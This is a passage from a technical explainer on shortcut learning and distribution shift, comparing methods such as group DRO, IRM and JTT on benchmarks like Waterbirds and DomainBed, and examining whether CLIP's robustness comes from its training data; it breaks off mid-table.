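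With the noise unchanged, the threshold is *m* = √2 − 1, or about 0.41. In the second row, the combined classifier has lost more than six points because of the spurious feature, yet it would still score higher on a benchmark with this shift than the classifier that avoids the feature.

Salaudeen and colleagues audited leading OOD datasets and found that most still show accuracy on the line and only a few are well specified. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) draws a similar division between datasets whose spurious signals shift strongly, including coloured digits, celebrity faces and Waterbirds, and those with the subtler shifts typical of Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's collection. All three strong examples have a known spurious feature, which researchers planted in two of them. For future benchmarks, Salaudeen and colleagues recommend looking for natural interventions,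 such as a pandemic, which can change correlations without anyone designing the change.

The choice of sources matters even within one dataset. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) describes coloured digits from three sources. Colour correlates with the label in two of them, and the relationship is reversed in the third. Standard algorithms do well on the first two and badly on the reversed one. Adding another source with the usual relationship left this gap in place, while adding a second reversed source largely closed it. Averaging over sources, or including two reversed ones, could therefore have hidden the reliance on colour.

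The argument depends partly on which models are plotted. If they differ a lot in general skill but hardly at all in their use of the spurious feature, a rising line can appear even on a well-specified benchmark. A rising line is therefore a reason to suspect a benchmark, and a stronger reason if the models are varied.

### The case for the usual benchmarks

Benchmarks that show the trend may still represent the shifts that occur in practice. The datasets in *WILDS* come from real applications, and on some of them, such as satellite images from later years, ID accuracy predicts OOD accuracy very well. If new data usually resemble these, a developer loses little by letting a model use every predictive feature. Some would add that a correlation that holds in both the old and the new data isn't spurious.

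Salaudeen and colleagues reply that this concerns only average accuracy. An association between gender and occupation, for example, may appear in both training and test data because it is widespread in society. A model that relies on it will score well on both and still fail people who don't fit the pattern. This is a good argument for measuring subgroups separately, but it doesn't show that average accuracy would mislead someone who cares about the average.

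No study has measured how often practical shifts reverse the trend in a representative sample of them. *WILDS* includes only datasets on which models lost accuracy, while Teney and colleagues searched for exceptions. The usual benchmarks may also be too easy. Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2025) point out in *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* that a single classifier can do well on every source in the prevailing datasets, so these datasets leave out cases where the right rule differs between sources.

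### Choosing a model

For a mild shift, such as new photographs collected in the same way, ID accuracy remains a good guide. It is a poor guide for choosing between models that all have high ID accuracy. Teney and colleagues criticise studies that tune every model for maximum ID accuracy, discard the rest, and then report no relationship between ID and OOD accuracy. In one such study, every method had an ID accuracy of 98–99%, so no relationship could have appeared. This procedure also discards any model with slightly lower ID accuracy but much higher OOD accuracy.

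Developers can avoid this by keeping versions from several stages of training and comparing them on labelled examples from the new source. A few hundred examples are often enough. With 400 independent examples, the margin of error for an accuracy of 80% is about 4 points, which is small compared with the range of 50% to 95% among tumour classifiers at the new hospital. The examples have to be varied, because accuracy on 400 patches from one slide is a poor guide to accuracy on the next. Developers should also set some examples aside for a final check, because the top score among many models on a small sample is partly due to luck.

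ID accuracy alone is not enough to choose between the rules when nothing is known about the new source. In the bird example, the background rule has the higher ID accuracy, but it is the better choice only if the background matches the bird often enough in the new photographs. It is better at a 92% match and worse at 85%.

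## Do training methods designed against shortcuts beat ordinary training?

Training methods designed against shortcuts beat ordinary training when developers know the shortcut in advance or can supply training data in which its correlation with the label varies. On natural shifts where nobody has identified a shortcut, carefully tuned ordinary training (empirical risk minimization, or ERM) has done about as well as any of these methods. The methods differ mainly in what information they need beyond inputs and labels.

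### Minimising the worst group's loss

ERM minimises the average loss, and the 56 waterbirds on land make up only 1.2% of that average in Waterbirds. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) minimises the loss of whichever group currently does worst:

$$\min_f \; \max_{g} \; \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

where *n*_g is the number of training examples in group *g*. During training, the algorithm gives more weight to groups with larger losses. It needs a group label for every training image, so for Waterbirds someone has to record the background as well as the bird. It doesn't need group labels for new images.

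Once a large network fits every training image, the loss is close to zero in all groups, so minimising the highest group loss, as group DRO does, offers no advantage over minimising the average. Sagawa and colleagues therefore combined group DRO with stronger regularisation, either raising the usual penalty on large parameters by a factor of 10,000 or stopping training early.

| Training on Waterbirds | ERM, average | ERM, worst group | Group DRO, average | Group DRO, worst group |
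|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 97.3% | 60.0% | 97.4% | 76.9% |
| Strong penalty | 95.7% | 21.3% | 96.6% | 84.6% |
| Early stopping | 93.8% | 6.7% | 93.2% | 86.0% |

The 79-point gap in the last row overstates the benefit of group DRO, because early stopping severely harms ERM. Group DRO's best result is 86.0% and ERM's is 60.0%, and some later papers obtained 70% or more with ERM on the same type of network. On the celebrity photographs, both methods scored 41.1% under standard training, while group DRO reached 88.3% with early stopping.

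Even with the strong penalty, accuracy on the smallest Waterbirds group was 15.4 points lower on test data than on training data, compared with 1.0 point for the largest group. To correct for this, Sagawa and colleagues also tried adding *C*/√*n*_g to each group's loss, where *n*_g is the number of training examples in the group and *C* is a constant the developer chooses. This term is about eight times as large for the 56 waterbirds on land as for the 3,498 landbirds on land, so training has to push the small group's loss lower.

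### Invariant risk minimisation

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) proposed a method, IRM, that needs no labels for the spurious feature but does need training data from several known sources, or environments, such as different countries. Cows might stand on grass in 80% of the pictures from one country and 90% of those from another, while the shape of a cow is the same in both. IRM searches for features whose relationship with the label is the same in every environment.

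Let Φ be the part of the network that turns an input into features, *w* the final classifier that turns features into a prediction, and *R*^e the average loss in environment *e*. IRM solves

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w} \sum_e R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w \circ \Phi) \;\text{ for every } e$$

The constraint requires a single final classifier to be the best one in every environment, which rules out an unstable cue. If colour matches the label in 80% of examples in one environment and 90% in another, the best log-odds to assign to colour are ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 in the first and ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 in the second, so no fixed weight is best in both. If shape matches the label in 75% of examples in every environment, the best log-odds are always ln(0.75/0.25) = 1.10.

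These numbers come from Coloured MNIST, the paper's main example, which uses coloured digits like those in the earlier experiments. The two classes are digits 0–4 and 5–9, and a quarter of the labels are flipped at random. In the test environment, colour matches the label for only 10% of the images.

| Method | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
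| ERM on grey digits | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible without colour | 75% | 75% |

The constrained problem is very hard to solve directly, so they trained the network with a penalty instead:

$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_e \Big[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \,\big\lVert \nabla_{w\,|\,w=1}\, R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \big\rVert^2 \Big]$$

Here Φ is the whole network and *w* is a single number that multiplies its output. The gradient is zero when scaling the output slightly up or down would not reduce the loss in that environment. The developer must choose λ, the strength of the penalty, and this choice later became central to the debate about IRM.

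*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) reports that when the spurious correlation in Waterbirds is strong, worst-group accuracy is 68% with ordinary training (ERM), 74% with IRM and 79% with group DRO. IRM improved on ERM by about half as much as group DRO did.

### When invariance cannot identify the core feature

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, used a simple model to work out when IRM succeeds. Each example has core features, whose relationship with the label is fixed, and *d*_e environmental features, whose average value for each class differs between environments. All features have normally distributed noise, and each environment has unlimited data. If the network's features are linear, IRM finds the best classifier based on core features when there are more than *d*_e environments, but its solution relies on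 environmental features when there are *d*_e or fewer.

An example with two environmental features shows why the count matters. Suppose the greenness of the ground and the brightness of the sky average 2 and 1 for cows in country A, and 1 and 2 in country B, with the signs reversed for camels. Each feature has noise with standard deviation 1. Each feature's average differs between the countries, but their sum averages 3 for cows in both. The best classifier based on the sum is the same in both countries, so it satisfies IRM's constraint. This classifier is right 98% of the time, compared with 84% for one based on a shape feature with mean 1 and the same noise. In a country where the averages for cows are −2 and −1, the classifier based on the sum is right less than 2% of the time.

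Adding training data from a third country where both features average 2 would make the problem detectable, because no weighted sum of the two features has the same average in all three countries. But photographs vary in far more than two ways, and Rosenfeld and colleagues expect practical datasets to have far fewer environments than environmental features.

They also proved that, with non-linear features, some networks behave almost exactly like the ideal classifier on the training environments and nearly minimise IRM's penalised objective, but still behave like an ERM network on almost all data from a sufficiently different environment. If the environmental features reverse there, accuracy is close to zero. This failure does not affect the penalty, which depends only on how the network behaves on the training data. The proof shows that such networks exist but does not show that gradient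 descent finds them.

*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) reduces Coloured MNIST to two bits, one for the digit and one for the colour. It shows that even on problems this simple, training with IRM's practical penalty can fail to find the invariant rule and can then generalise worse than ERM. Arjovsky and colleagues had proved a result only for the linear case, and it requires more environments as the model grows, although two were often enough in their experiments.

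### Just Train Twice and last-layer retraining

Labelling the background of every training image takes a lot of work. Just Train Twice (JTT), one of two popular methods that reduce this work, briefly trains a weak model by ERM, then trains the final model with extra weight on the training examples the weak model got wrong. After early stopping, the ERM network of Sagawa and colleagues correctly classified only 7.1% of training images in the worst Waterbirds group. With that network as the weak model, JTT would give extra weight to nearly all of that group. JTT needs no group labels to find these examples, but it depends on the weak model making its errors because of the shortcut. It can also give extra weight to mislabelled examples.

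Kirichenko and colleagues proposed deep feature reweighting, which retrains only the last layer of an ERM network on a small set with equal numbers of examples from each group. It needs group labels only for this small set. The method relies on ERM having already learned the core feature. Tsoy and Konstantinov's experiments on Waterbirds partly support this assumption, because a clean last layer removed most of the extra errors.

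| Method | Extra information for training |
|---|---|
| Group DRO | Group label for every training example |
| IRM | Source of every training example |
| Just Train Twice | None |
| Last-layer retraining | Group labels for a small balanced set |

Developers usually need more labels than the table suggests, because they also need them to choose settings such as when to stop training. Researchers often choose the settings with the highest worst-group accuracy on a validation set, which requires group labels even for JTT. Delzer and Bender (2026) warn in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* that this approach becomes unreliable when the validation data contain few exceptions. With 20 exceptions, for example, the margin of error around an accuracy of 80% is about 18 points, which is larger than most differences between methods.

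### DomainBed and the problem of choosing settings

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built the DomainBed test suite to compare domain generalisation methods. They held out each source of each dataset in turn and trained on the rest. They tried each method with 20 random choices of settings and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

Their main argument was that choosing settings is part of the learning problem. A developer who has no data from the new source cannot pick the λ that works best there. A method that leaves this choice open is therefore incomplete, and a paper that made the choice using test data has given its method information that a real user would lack. They compared three ways of choosing:

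| Data used to choose settings | ERM, average over datasets | Best other method, average | ERM, Coloured MNIST | IRM, Coloured MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out examples from the training sources | 67.0% | 67.2% | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Each training source held out in turn | 63.8% | 64.7% | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Examples from the test source | 68.9% | 69.4% | 58.5% | 70.2% |

No method beat the average accuracy of ordinary training, or empirical risk minimization (ERM), by more than one point under any of the model-selection rules. ERM also beat the best published results on four of the datasets, including PACS, where it scored 85.7% against 84.5%. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attribute this partly to a larger network and stronger data augmentation, and acknowledge that rival methods might improve with the same changes.

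The Coloured MNIST columns explain much of the later criticism. IRM beats ERM by almost 12 points when researchers choose its settings using the test source, but the advantage disappears when they use the training sources. In the original experiment, IRM scored 70.8% on the training sources and ERM 87.4%, so researchers who choose by training-source accuracy will reject a network that ignores colour. Teney and colleagues criticised this way of choosing, while Salaudeen and colleagues object to the datasets themselves.

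The main result still holds for a developer who knows nothing about the new source, but these criticisms show that DomainBed's results cannot distinguish a bad training objective from a good one with badly chosen settings. Its test of group DRO is similarly limited because it treats each source as a group. In Coloured MNIST, colour predicts the label better than shape does in every training source, so giving more weight to the source with the highest loss would not teach a model to ignore colour. Grouping examples by both label and colour would have separated out those that break the usual link between the two.

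### Comparisons on other shifts

*WILDS* compared ordinary training (ERM) with IRM and several other methods on shifts from real applications. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* summarises the comparison, reporting that the other methods had no consistent advantage over ERM. It also describes a study in which models judged whether one sentence follows from another. IRM helped little when the environments were natural genres of text, but it worked better when the researchers constructed environments that differed in how common a known bias was.

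Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, tested 26 algorithms on 168 pairs of training and test data, using more than 100,000 models. Five datasets record several attributes of each image, such as an object's shape, its colour and the background colour. The researchers sampled selectively from these datasets to correlate an attribute with the label, make some of its values rare or remove some values. They made 33 combinations of these shifts in each of the five datasets and added three *WILDS* datasets with natural shifts.

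Simple data augmentation, such as random changes to an image's colours and geometry, did best overall, ahead of methods designed specifically for robustness. A method that helped with one kind of shift tended to help with the others. Several shifts at once were usually harder than one, but when one shift was much harder than the rest, adding the easier ones made little difference.

How well augmentation works probably depends on which attributes the researchers varied. Random recolouring weakens any link between colour and label, and the researchers varied colour in several of the datasets. Jeon and colleagues illustrate spurious correlation with a training set in which every square is red, every ellipse yellow and every heart blue. Such a set contains no exceptions for group DRO to weight, but augmentation can still create some by recolouring the shapes.

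Delzer and Bender tested correction methods under conditions they consider typical of medicine, with little data, a very strong spurious correlation and the same correlation in the validation set. They compared group DRO and last-layer retraining with three methods based on explainable AI, which tries to show what a model's decisions depend on. One of the three finds a direction *v* in the network's internal features that represents an artefact such as a watermark. It then replaces the features *a* of each image with

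$$a' = (I - vv^\top)\,a + vv^\top z$$

where *v* has length 1 and *z* is the average for images without the artefact. Every image then looks to the later layers as if it had no watermark. If the core feature partly lies in the same direction, the correction removes some of it as well.

The explanation-based methods generally did better than the other two, and counterfactual knowledge distillation was the most consistent. It generates minimally altered images that change the model's decision, then adds them to the training data to break the correlation. It was also the only one of the five methods that needed no group labels. Delzer and Bender tried to infer the labels for the other methods by clustering heatmaps of the pixels that influenced each decision, but this worked poorly with complex features and very small groups.

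The comparison is weaker because Bender also co-authored the winning method, and because the study applied group DRO to an already biased network, whereas developers normally use it from the start of training. It still shows a practical problem with methods that need group labels, since these labels are hardest to obtain when exceptions are rare.

### The price of ignoring a cue

A method that removes a spurious feature should lose accuracy wherever the feature still helps. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) measured this trade-off for IRM in text classification. It planted a cue in each of three datasets in three ways: inserting words that depended on the label, inserting words linked to a hidden cause of the label, or selecting texts in which an existing feature matched the label. The cue's correlation with the label differed in strength between two training environments and reversed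 in the OOD test.

IRM lost between 2.2 and 11.7 points on data like the training data in all nine cases, and gained between 6.9 and 58.1 points when the cue reversed. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how often the cue will reverse. If a share *r* of future texts comes from the reversed distribution and the rest resembles the training data, IRM has the higher overall accuracy when

$$r > \frac{\text{loss on familiar data}}{\text{loss on familiar data} + \text{gain on reversed data}}$$

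| Task and source of the cue | Familiar data, ERM → IRM | Reversed cue, ERM → IRM | Reversed share at which IRM breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film genre, words that depend on the label | 81.2% → 79.0% | 14.7% → 72.8% | 4% |
| Helpfulness of book reviews, words that depend on the label | 81.4% → 75.8% | 11.7% → 67.2% | 9% |
| News topic, hidden common cause | 86.2% → 74.5% | 24.4% → 69.9% | 20% |
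| News topic, selected texts | 92.6% → 88.1% | 75.6% → 83.6% | 36% |

The trade-off was worse when the cue had a meaning of its own. In the film reviews with actors' names added, a strong IRM penalty raised accuracy by 9.7 points over ERM, to 67.1%, when the name conflicted with the label, but lowered it by 14.4 points, to 72.6%, when the name matched the label. By the same calculation, about 60% of such reviews would have to contain a misleading name for IRM to be more accurate than ERM overall. IRM also lowered accuracy on reviews without added names, from 75.9% to 71.6%.

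IRM had a much easier task here than in DomainBed. The cue was usually simple, the researchers varied its strength between environments, and they trained only a linear classifier on top of a fixed language model. The setup also had one unstable feature and two environments, a case in which Rosenfeld and colleagues' linear theorem predicts success. A test with biographies was more natural because the link between gender and profession already existed in the data. IRM raised average accuracy from 43.4% to 78.8% when that link reversed, but the researchers had again resampled the texts to create suitable environments.

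### Removing one shortcut can strengthen another

Waterbirds has one planted shortcut, but real images usually contain several. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, found an unexpected one in ImageNet. Many training pictures of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters across the middle, probably because they came from the websites of carton factories. When they put a similar watermark on all the validation images, a ResNet-50's overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, while its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points.

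The UrbanCars dataset was built to study two shortcuts under controlled conditions. Each picture shows a city car or a country car, such as a truck, with a background and a second object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. The background and the object each match the type of car in 95% of training images, independently of each other, so both fail to match in only 0.25%. The table gives accuracies calculated from the UrbanCars results.

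| Method | Familiar mix | Only background misleading | Only object misleading | Both misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 97.6% | 82.3% | 86.4% | 28.4% |
| Group DRO, both cues labelled | 91.6% | 80.7% | 88.0% | 75.2% |
| Group DRO, only background labelled | 96.0% | 91.8% | 69.1% | 39.5% |
| Group DRO, only object labelled | 95.7% | 64.3% | 95.2% | 40.8% |
| Last-layer retraining, both labelled | 89.7% | 79.0% | 82.8% | 44.5% |
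| Last-layer retraining, only background labelled | 97.4% | 87.6% | 83.8% | 38.5% |
| JTT, weak model trained for one pass | 95.9% | 87.8% | 82.6% | 55.8% |
| JTT, weak model trained for two passes | 94.6% | 71.3% | 89.3% | 42.5% |

When only the background was labelled, group DRO made the network depend much less on the background and much more on the object. This follows from its objective, because each group combines a type of car with a type of background, and the object still matches the car 95% of the time in every group. Relying on the object therefore lowers the loss of all groups.

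JTT had the same problem, although it uses no training labels for the cues. After one pass, the weak model's predictions matched the background in 83% of validation images and the object in 61%. After two passes, both figures were a little over 71%. Its errors therefore mainly reflect the background shortcut after one pass and reflect the object more after two, but a developer who doesn't know that there are two shortcuts has no reason to look for both.

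Li and colleagues also report weaker evidence that correcting one shortcut strengthened another on ImageNet. Repainting training images in other styles, which should reduce texture bias, increased the watermark's effect on carton accuracy from 30 to 36 points. That difference is only three images, because ImageNet has 50 validation images per class.

Their own method trains a separate last layer on each kind of altered image, such as images with swapped backgrounds. Another classifier detects the kind of shift, and the method uses this to combine the layers' predictions. Its accuracy on UrbanCars was 90.8% when both cues were misleading and 96.7% on the familiar mix. It does not need a shortcut label for each image, but the developers have to know which shortcuts exist and how to alter them.

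### Known groups and unknown shifts

The large gains on Waterbirds are consistent with the lack of gains in DomainBed because the two results concern different guarantees. Group DRO aims to guarantee accuracy on any mixture of groups. Accuracy on a mixture is a weighted average of the accuracies on the individual groups, so a model that is at least 86% accurate on all four Waterbirds groups is at least 86% accurate on any mixture of them, including a test set made up entirely of waterbirds on land.

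The guarantee assumes that the images *within* each group keep the same distribution. A new hospital or drawing style changes the images themselves, not just the proportions of the groups, so accuracy there can fall below the worst-group accuracy measured on the old groups. UrbanCars shows that the assumption can also fail less obviously, when every background, object and car is familiar but the proportions of misleading objects change within the developers' groups.

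*Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of bird species within the minority groups of Waterbirds. Most existing methods lost noticeable worst-group accuracy, although each group still had the same type of bird (waterbird or landbird) and background. Last-layer retraining also lost substantial accuracy after a similar change to coloured digits. The paper's own method allows for some variation within groups and kept its accuracy better, but it still relies on an assumption about how far a group can change.

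### When no practical method can succeed

Even with suitable training sources, finding the core feature may require too much data or too much computation. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* studies both limits mathematically. Let *d* be the number of dimensions in the data, *k* the number that carry the stable relationship, *E* the number of environments and γ a measure of how much the spurious features vary between environments. In one linear model, the number of examples needed from each environment is proportional to

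$$\frac{k(d-k)}{E\,\gamma^2}$$

Halving the variation between environments therefore quadruples the data needed. If the relationship between the spurious features and the label is the same in every environment, no amount of data is enough to identify the core feature in this model. The formula also requires the environments to vary in every spurious direction, so a large change in one background feature does not make up for a lack of change in another.

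The computational result applies when there is enough data. The paper constructs problems in which exhaustive search can find the core feature, but only in exponential time. Any fast algorithm that succeeded on these problems could also find a few predictive features hidden among many, a problem that is assumed, but not proved, to be hard. The result concerns the hardest cases rather than typical photographs. On smaller synthetic problems, exhaustive search matched the accuracy of the best fast method with up to 27 times fewer examples.

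The paper's experiments on standard datasets suggest that better data can matter more than the choice of method. Removing the shared spurious correlation from Waterbirds raised ERM's worst-group accuracy from 68% to 84%, higher than the 79% group DRO had reached with the correlation in place. Group DRO's lead over ERM also shrank from 11 points to three.

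## Does pretraining on larger and more varied data lift models above the trend?

Pretraining on larger and more varied data does lift models above the trend on several natural shifts, in some cases by tens of percentage points. The clearest example is CLIP, which OpenAI trained in 2021 to match images with captions. Later experiments showed that its advantage came from the images in its training data rather than from the captions or the loss function. Part of the advantage arises because the web already contains many drawings, paintings and blurred photographs like those used as unfamiliar data in ImageNet-era test sets. Pretraining has helped much less when the spurious correlation is also common on the web.

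### How CLIP learns and classifies

CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder. Each turns its input into an embedding, which is a list of numbers, and both embeddings have the same length. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained both encoders on 400 million pairs of images and the text that accompanied them online. To cover many subjects, they searched for pairs whose text contained any of 500,000 words and names, and kept at most about 20,000 pairs for each word or name.

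Training uses batches of 32,768 pairs. The model has to match each image to its own caption among all the captions in the batch, and each caption to its own image. If *v*ᵢ is the embedding of image *i* and *u*ⱼ that of caption *j*, the loss for the images is

$$-\sum_{i} \log \frac{e^{\cos(v_i,\,u_i)/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{\cos(v_i,\,u_j)/\tau}}$$

where cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction, and τ controls how much small differences count. The loss for the captions has the same form with the roles swapped. Radford and colleagues chose this task for its efficiency. A model that predicted the exact words of each caption learned to recognise ImageNet's classes about twelve times more slowly.

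To classify a picture, a user writes a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a cow", and takes the class whose caption embedding is most similar to the picture's. If the similarity is 0.30 for "cow" and 0.25 for "seashore", and τ is 0.01, the model rates "cow" as e⁵ (about 150) times as likely as "seashore". This is called zero-shot use because CLIP needs no labelled training pictures from ImageNet to classify ImageNet's images.

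### How far CLIP rose above the trend

The best zero-shot CLIP model correctly classified 76.2% of ImageNet's test images, matching ResNet-101, a network trained on ImageNet. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* compares the two models on five natural distribution shifts.

| Test set | ResNet-101 | Zero-shot CLIP | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 64.3% | 70.1% | 5.8 points |
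| ImageNet-Sketch | 25.2% | 60.2% | 35.0 points |
| ObjectNet | 32.6% | 72.3% | 39.7 points |
| ImageNet-R | 37.7% | 88.9% | 51.2 points |
| ImageNet-A | 2.7% | 77.1% | 74.4 points |

Since both models have the same ImageNet accuracy, the differences are close to CLIP's effective robustness, which is how far its accuracy exceeds what the trend predicts. On ImageNetV2, the line that Baek and colleagues fitted predicts about 64% for a model with that ImageNet accuracy, which is what ResNet-101 scored. The figure for ImageNet-A overstates CLIP's advantage, because that set contains only photographs that ResNet-50, a network similar to ResNet-101, got wrong.

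Radford and colleagues reasoned that a model not trained on ImageNet cannot exploit patterns specific to ImageNet, but can still exploit spurious correlations that its own training data share with the test set. They also repeatedly checked accuracy on full validation sets while developing CLIP, so the comparison was not entirely blind.

Zero-shot classification also helps when the classes change. One video dataset includes the class "person", which ImageNet lacks, so an ImageNet network has to pool its predictions for baseball player, bridegroom and scuba diver. Writing captions with the dataset's own class names raised CLIP's accuracy on that dataset by 26.9 points. This advantage explains little of the results in the table, since the same change added 2.3 points on ObjectNet and nothing on the other four sets.

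### Captions, loss function or images?

CLIP differed from ImageNet networks in the number and kind of its training images, its use of captions in training and testing, and its loss function. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022), Fang, Ilharco and colleagues examined these differences one at a time. They ruled out the number of images because networks trained on fractions of ImageNet had stayed on the trend.

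"Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)" tested the effect of captions using images that had both captions and class labels. It traced ImageNet photographs back to Flickr and recovered the original titles, descriptions or tags for 463,622 of them. For 94% of these photographs, the text included the name of the class. It then trained one ResNet-50 on the captions with CLIP's method and another on the class labels in the ordinary way. The two models followed the same trend, and neither came close to the robustness of OpenAI's CLIP. Starting from OpenAI's text encoder, which was trained on 400 million image-text pairs, raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

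In the next experiment, Fang and colleagues kept a varied set of images but removed nearly all of the language. They started with a network that had learned from the images in YFCC-15M, a collection of about 15 million captioned photographs, by matching altered copies of the same picture without using captions. They then fine-tuned it as an ordinary classifier on the 11% of images whose captions named exactly one ImageNet class. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and 18.8% on average on the shifted test sets. A CLIP model trained on YFCC-15M with captions scored 37.9% and 19.9%, so the two models had similar effective robustness.

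They also tried more than a hundred wordings of the test captions. Some raised effective robustness, but only by lowering accuracy, as random guessing does. Networks trained on ImageNet images with losses similar to CLIP's had little or no effective robustness.

Fang and colleagues conclude that the training distribution accounts for almost all of CLIP's robustness. Captions help indirectly, because they let developers use varied images from the web without labelling them by hand. The experiments give stronger evidence against other causes than for any specific property of the training distribution, a term that covers everything about the images, including the variety of the photographs and the number of drawings among them. The models were also much less accurate on ImageNet than OpenAI's best, so captions could still matter at larger scales than these experiments tested.

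### Removing images that resemble the test

CLIP would have an unfair advantage if its training data contained the test images. Radford and colleagues checked 35 datasets for this overlap and found that it affected 3.2% of test images on average. The overlap changed overall accuracy by no more than 0.1 percentage points on 28 of the datasets, and raised it by at most 0.6 points on any dataset.

A test image can also resemble training images without being a copy of one. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) studied CLIP models trained on LAION, a public collection of captioned web images. They measured the similarity of two images by comparing their embeddings in an existing CLIP model. A model trained on LAION correctly classified 35% of the test sketches with no close match in the training data,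 and up to 69% of those with a duplicate.

They then removed every training image that resembled a test image more closely than any ImageNet training photograph did, which left the web data no closer to the test set than ImageNet is. For ImageNet-Sketch, this removed 8.3 million of about 201 million images. The table gives the accuracy of CLIP models trained from scratch on the full and reduced sets. All of these sets included ImageNet's training photographs.

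| Training data | ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 201 million images | 68.7% | 50.2% | 72.9% | 44.0% |
| Without close matches to ImageNet-Sketch | 68.3% | 44.8% | 69.4% | 44.1% |
| Without close matches to any of six test sets | 68.1% | 44.1% | 67.9% | 44.4% |

The trend predicts about 14% accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch for a network with this ImageNet accuracy. The model was about 36 points above the trend before the removal and 31 points above it afterwards, so it kept roughly 85% of its gain.

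### Removing a whole style

If a test image is a sketch of a dog, this method removes similar sketches of dogs but leaves the sketches of cats. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) found that at least 6.4% of the images in the most heavily reduced set were renditions, meaning sketches, paintings and other pictures with flat or simplified textures. The confirmed share in ImageNet was only 0.4%.

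To remove the style altogether, they labelled 19,000 random LAION images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, and trained classifiers to sort the rest. They set strict thresholds, which discarded many usable images but gave fairly pure sets of 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions. They also cleaned the test sets, several of which contained images of the wrong kind.

CLIP models trained only on the natural images did noticeably worse on renditions than models trained on the usual mixture. The researchers conclude that a significant portion of CLIP's performance comes from training on the same kind of image, and that web-scale training "merely creates the illusion of OOD generalization". In held-out samples, 2% to 5% of the images that the classifier accepted as natural were something else. Any drawings left in the training set would have helped the model on renditions,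 so the true effect of removing the style may be somewhat larger.

Still, calling all of CLIP's gain an "illusion" is too strong. The same study found that training on one kind of image helps somewhat with the other. Its results also concern renditions, whereas the 2023 measurements found that LAION is about as similar to the pictures in ObjectNet, ImageNet-A and ImageNetV2 as ImageNet is. Recognising a sketched dog after seeing photographs of dogs and sketches of cats would also be useful generalisation, even though it requires some exposure to sketches.

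Zero-shot CLIP classified only 88% of MNIST's handwritten digits correctly, fewer than a linear classifier trained on the raw pixels. Radford and colleagues searched CLIP's training data and found almost no images resembling these digits. They concluded that CLIP does little to solve brittle generalisation, and instead relies on training data so varied that nearly everything is effectively in-distribution.

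### The choice of familiar data

Effective robustness compares models that have the same accuracy on ImageNet. For an ImageNet network this is in-distribution accuracy, but for CLIP, ImageNet is one more new dataset. Shi and colleagues objected to this in 2023 and added a second source of familiar data, YFCC-15M. The definition then becomes

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{OOD}}(f) - \beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{ImageNet}}(f),\ \text{acc}_{\text{YFCC}}(f)\big)$$

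where β predicts accuracy on the new data from both familiar accuracies. According to Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP*, none of the models that Shi and colleagues tested was significantly more robust than the others by this measure, CLIP included.

For example, suppose an ImageNet network and a CLIP model both score 76% on ImageNet, but 25% and 60% on sketches. Judged by ImageNet accuracy alone, CLIP is 35 points more robust. But if CLIP also scores much higher on web photographs, and models that score higher on web photographs generally score higher on sketches, then β predicts a higher sketch score for CLIP, and that advantage in robustness can disappear.

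The objection concerns why CLIP is accurate. CLIP may handle unfamiliar images no better than other models do, and score higher because more of the test images resemble its training data. Its accuracy is the same either way, so someone who needs to classify sketches should still prefer it.

### New distortions for web-scale models

Tests with artificially corrupted images have the same problem. ImageNet-C adds distortions such as blur and JPEG compression to ImageNet's pictures, but the web is full of blurred and compressed photographs. Li, Klein and colleagues report in *LAION-C* that recent models' scores on ImageNet-era OOD benchmarks are saturating. High scores on these benchmarks no longer show whether a model generalises better or has trained on similar distortions.

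LAION-C therefore uses six new kinds of distortion, designed to be unfamiliar even to models trained on web-scale data. The distortions were hard for current models, including Google's Gemini and OpenAI's GPT-4o, yet the best models matched or outperformed the best human observers. A few years earlier, models had lost accuracy on ImageNetV2 while people had not.

This is better evidence of generalisation than a high score on ImageNet-C if the distortions are rare in the training data. Outsiders cannot check how rare they are for models whose training data are secret. The distortions are also synthetic, so the result may not carry over to natural shifts.

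### Why fine-tuning erodes the gain

Radford and colleagues also trained a linear classifier on CLIP's image features, using ImageNet's labelled training images. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, but average accuracy on the shifted datasets fell slightly.

| Test set | Change after training on ImageNet's labels |
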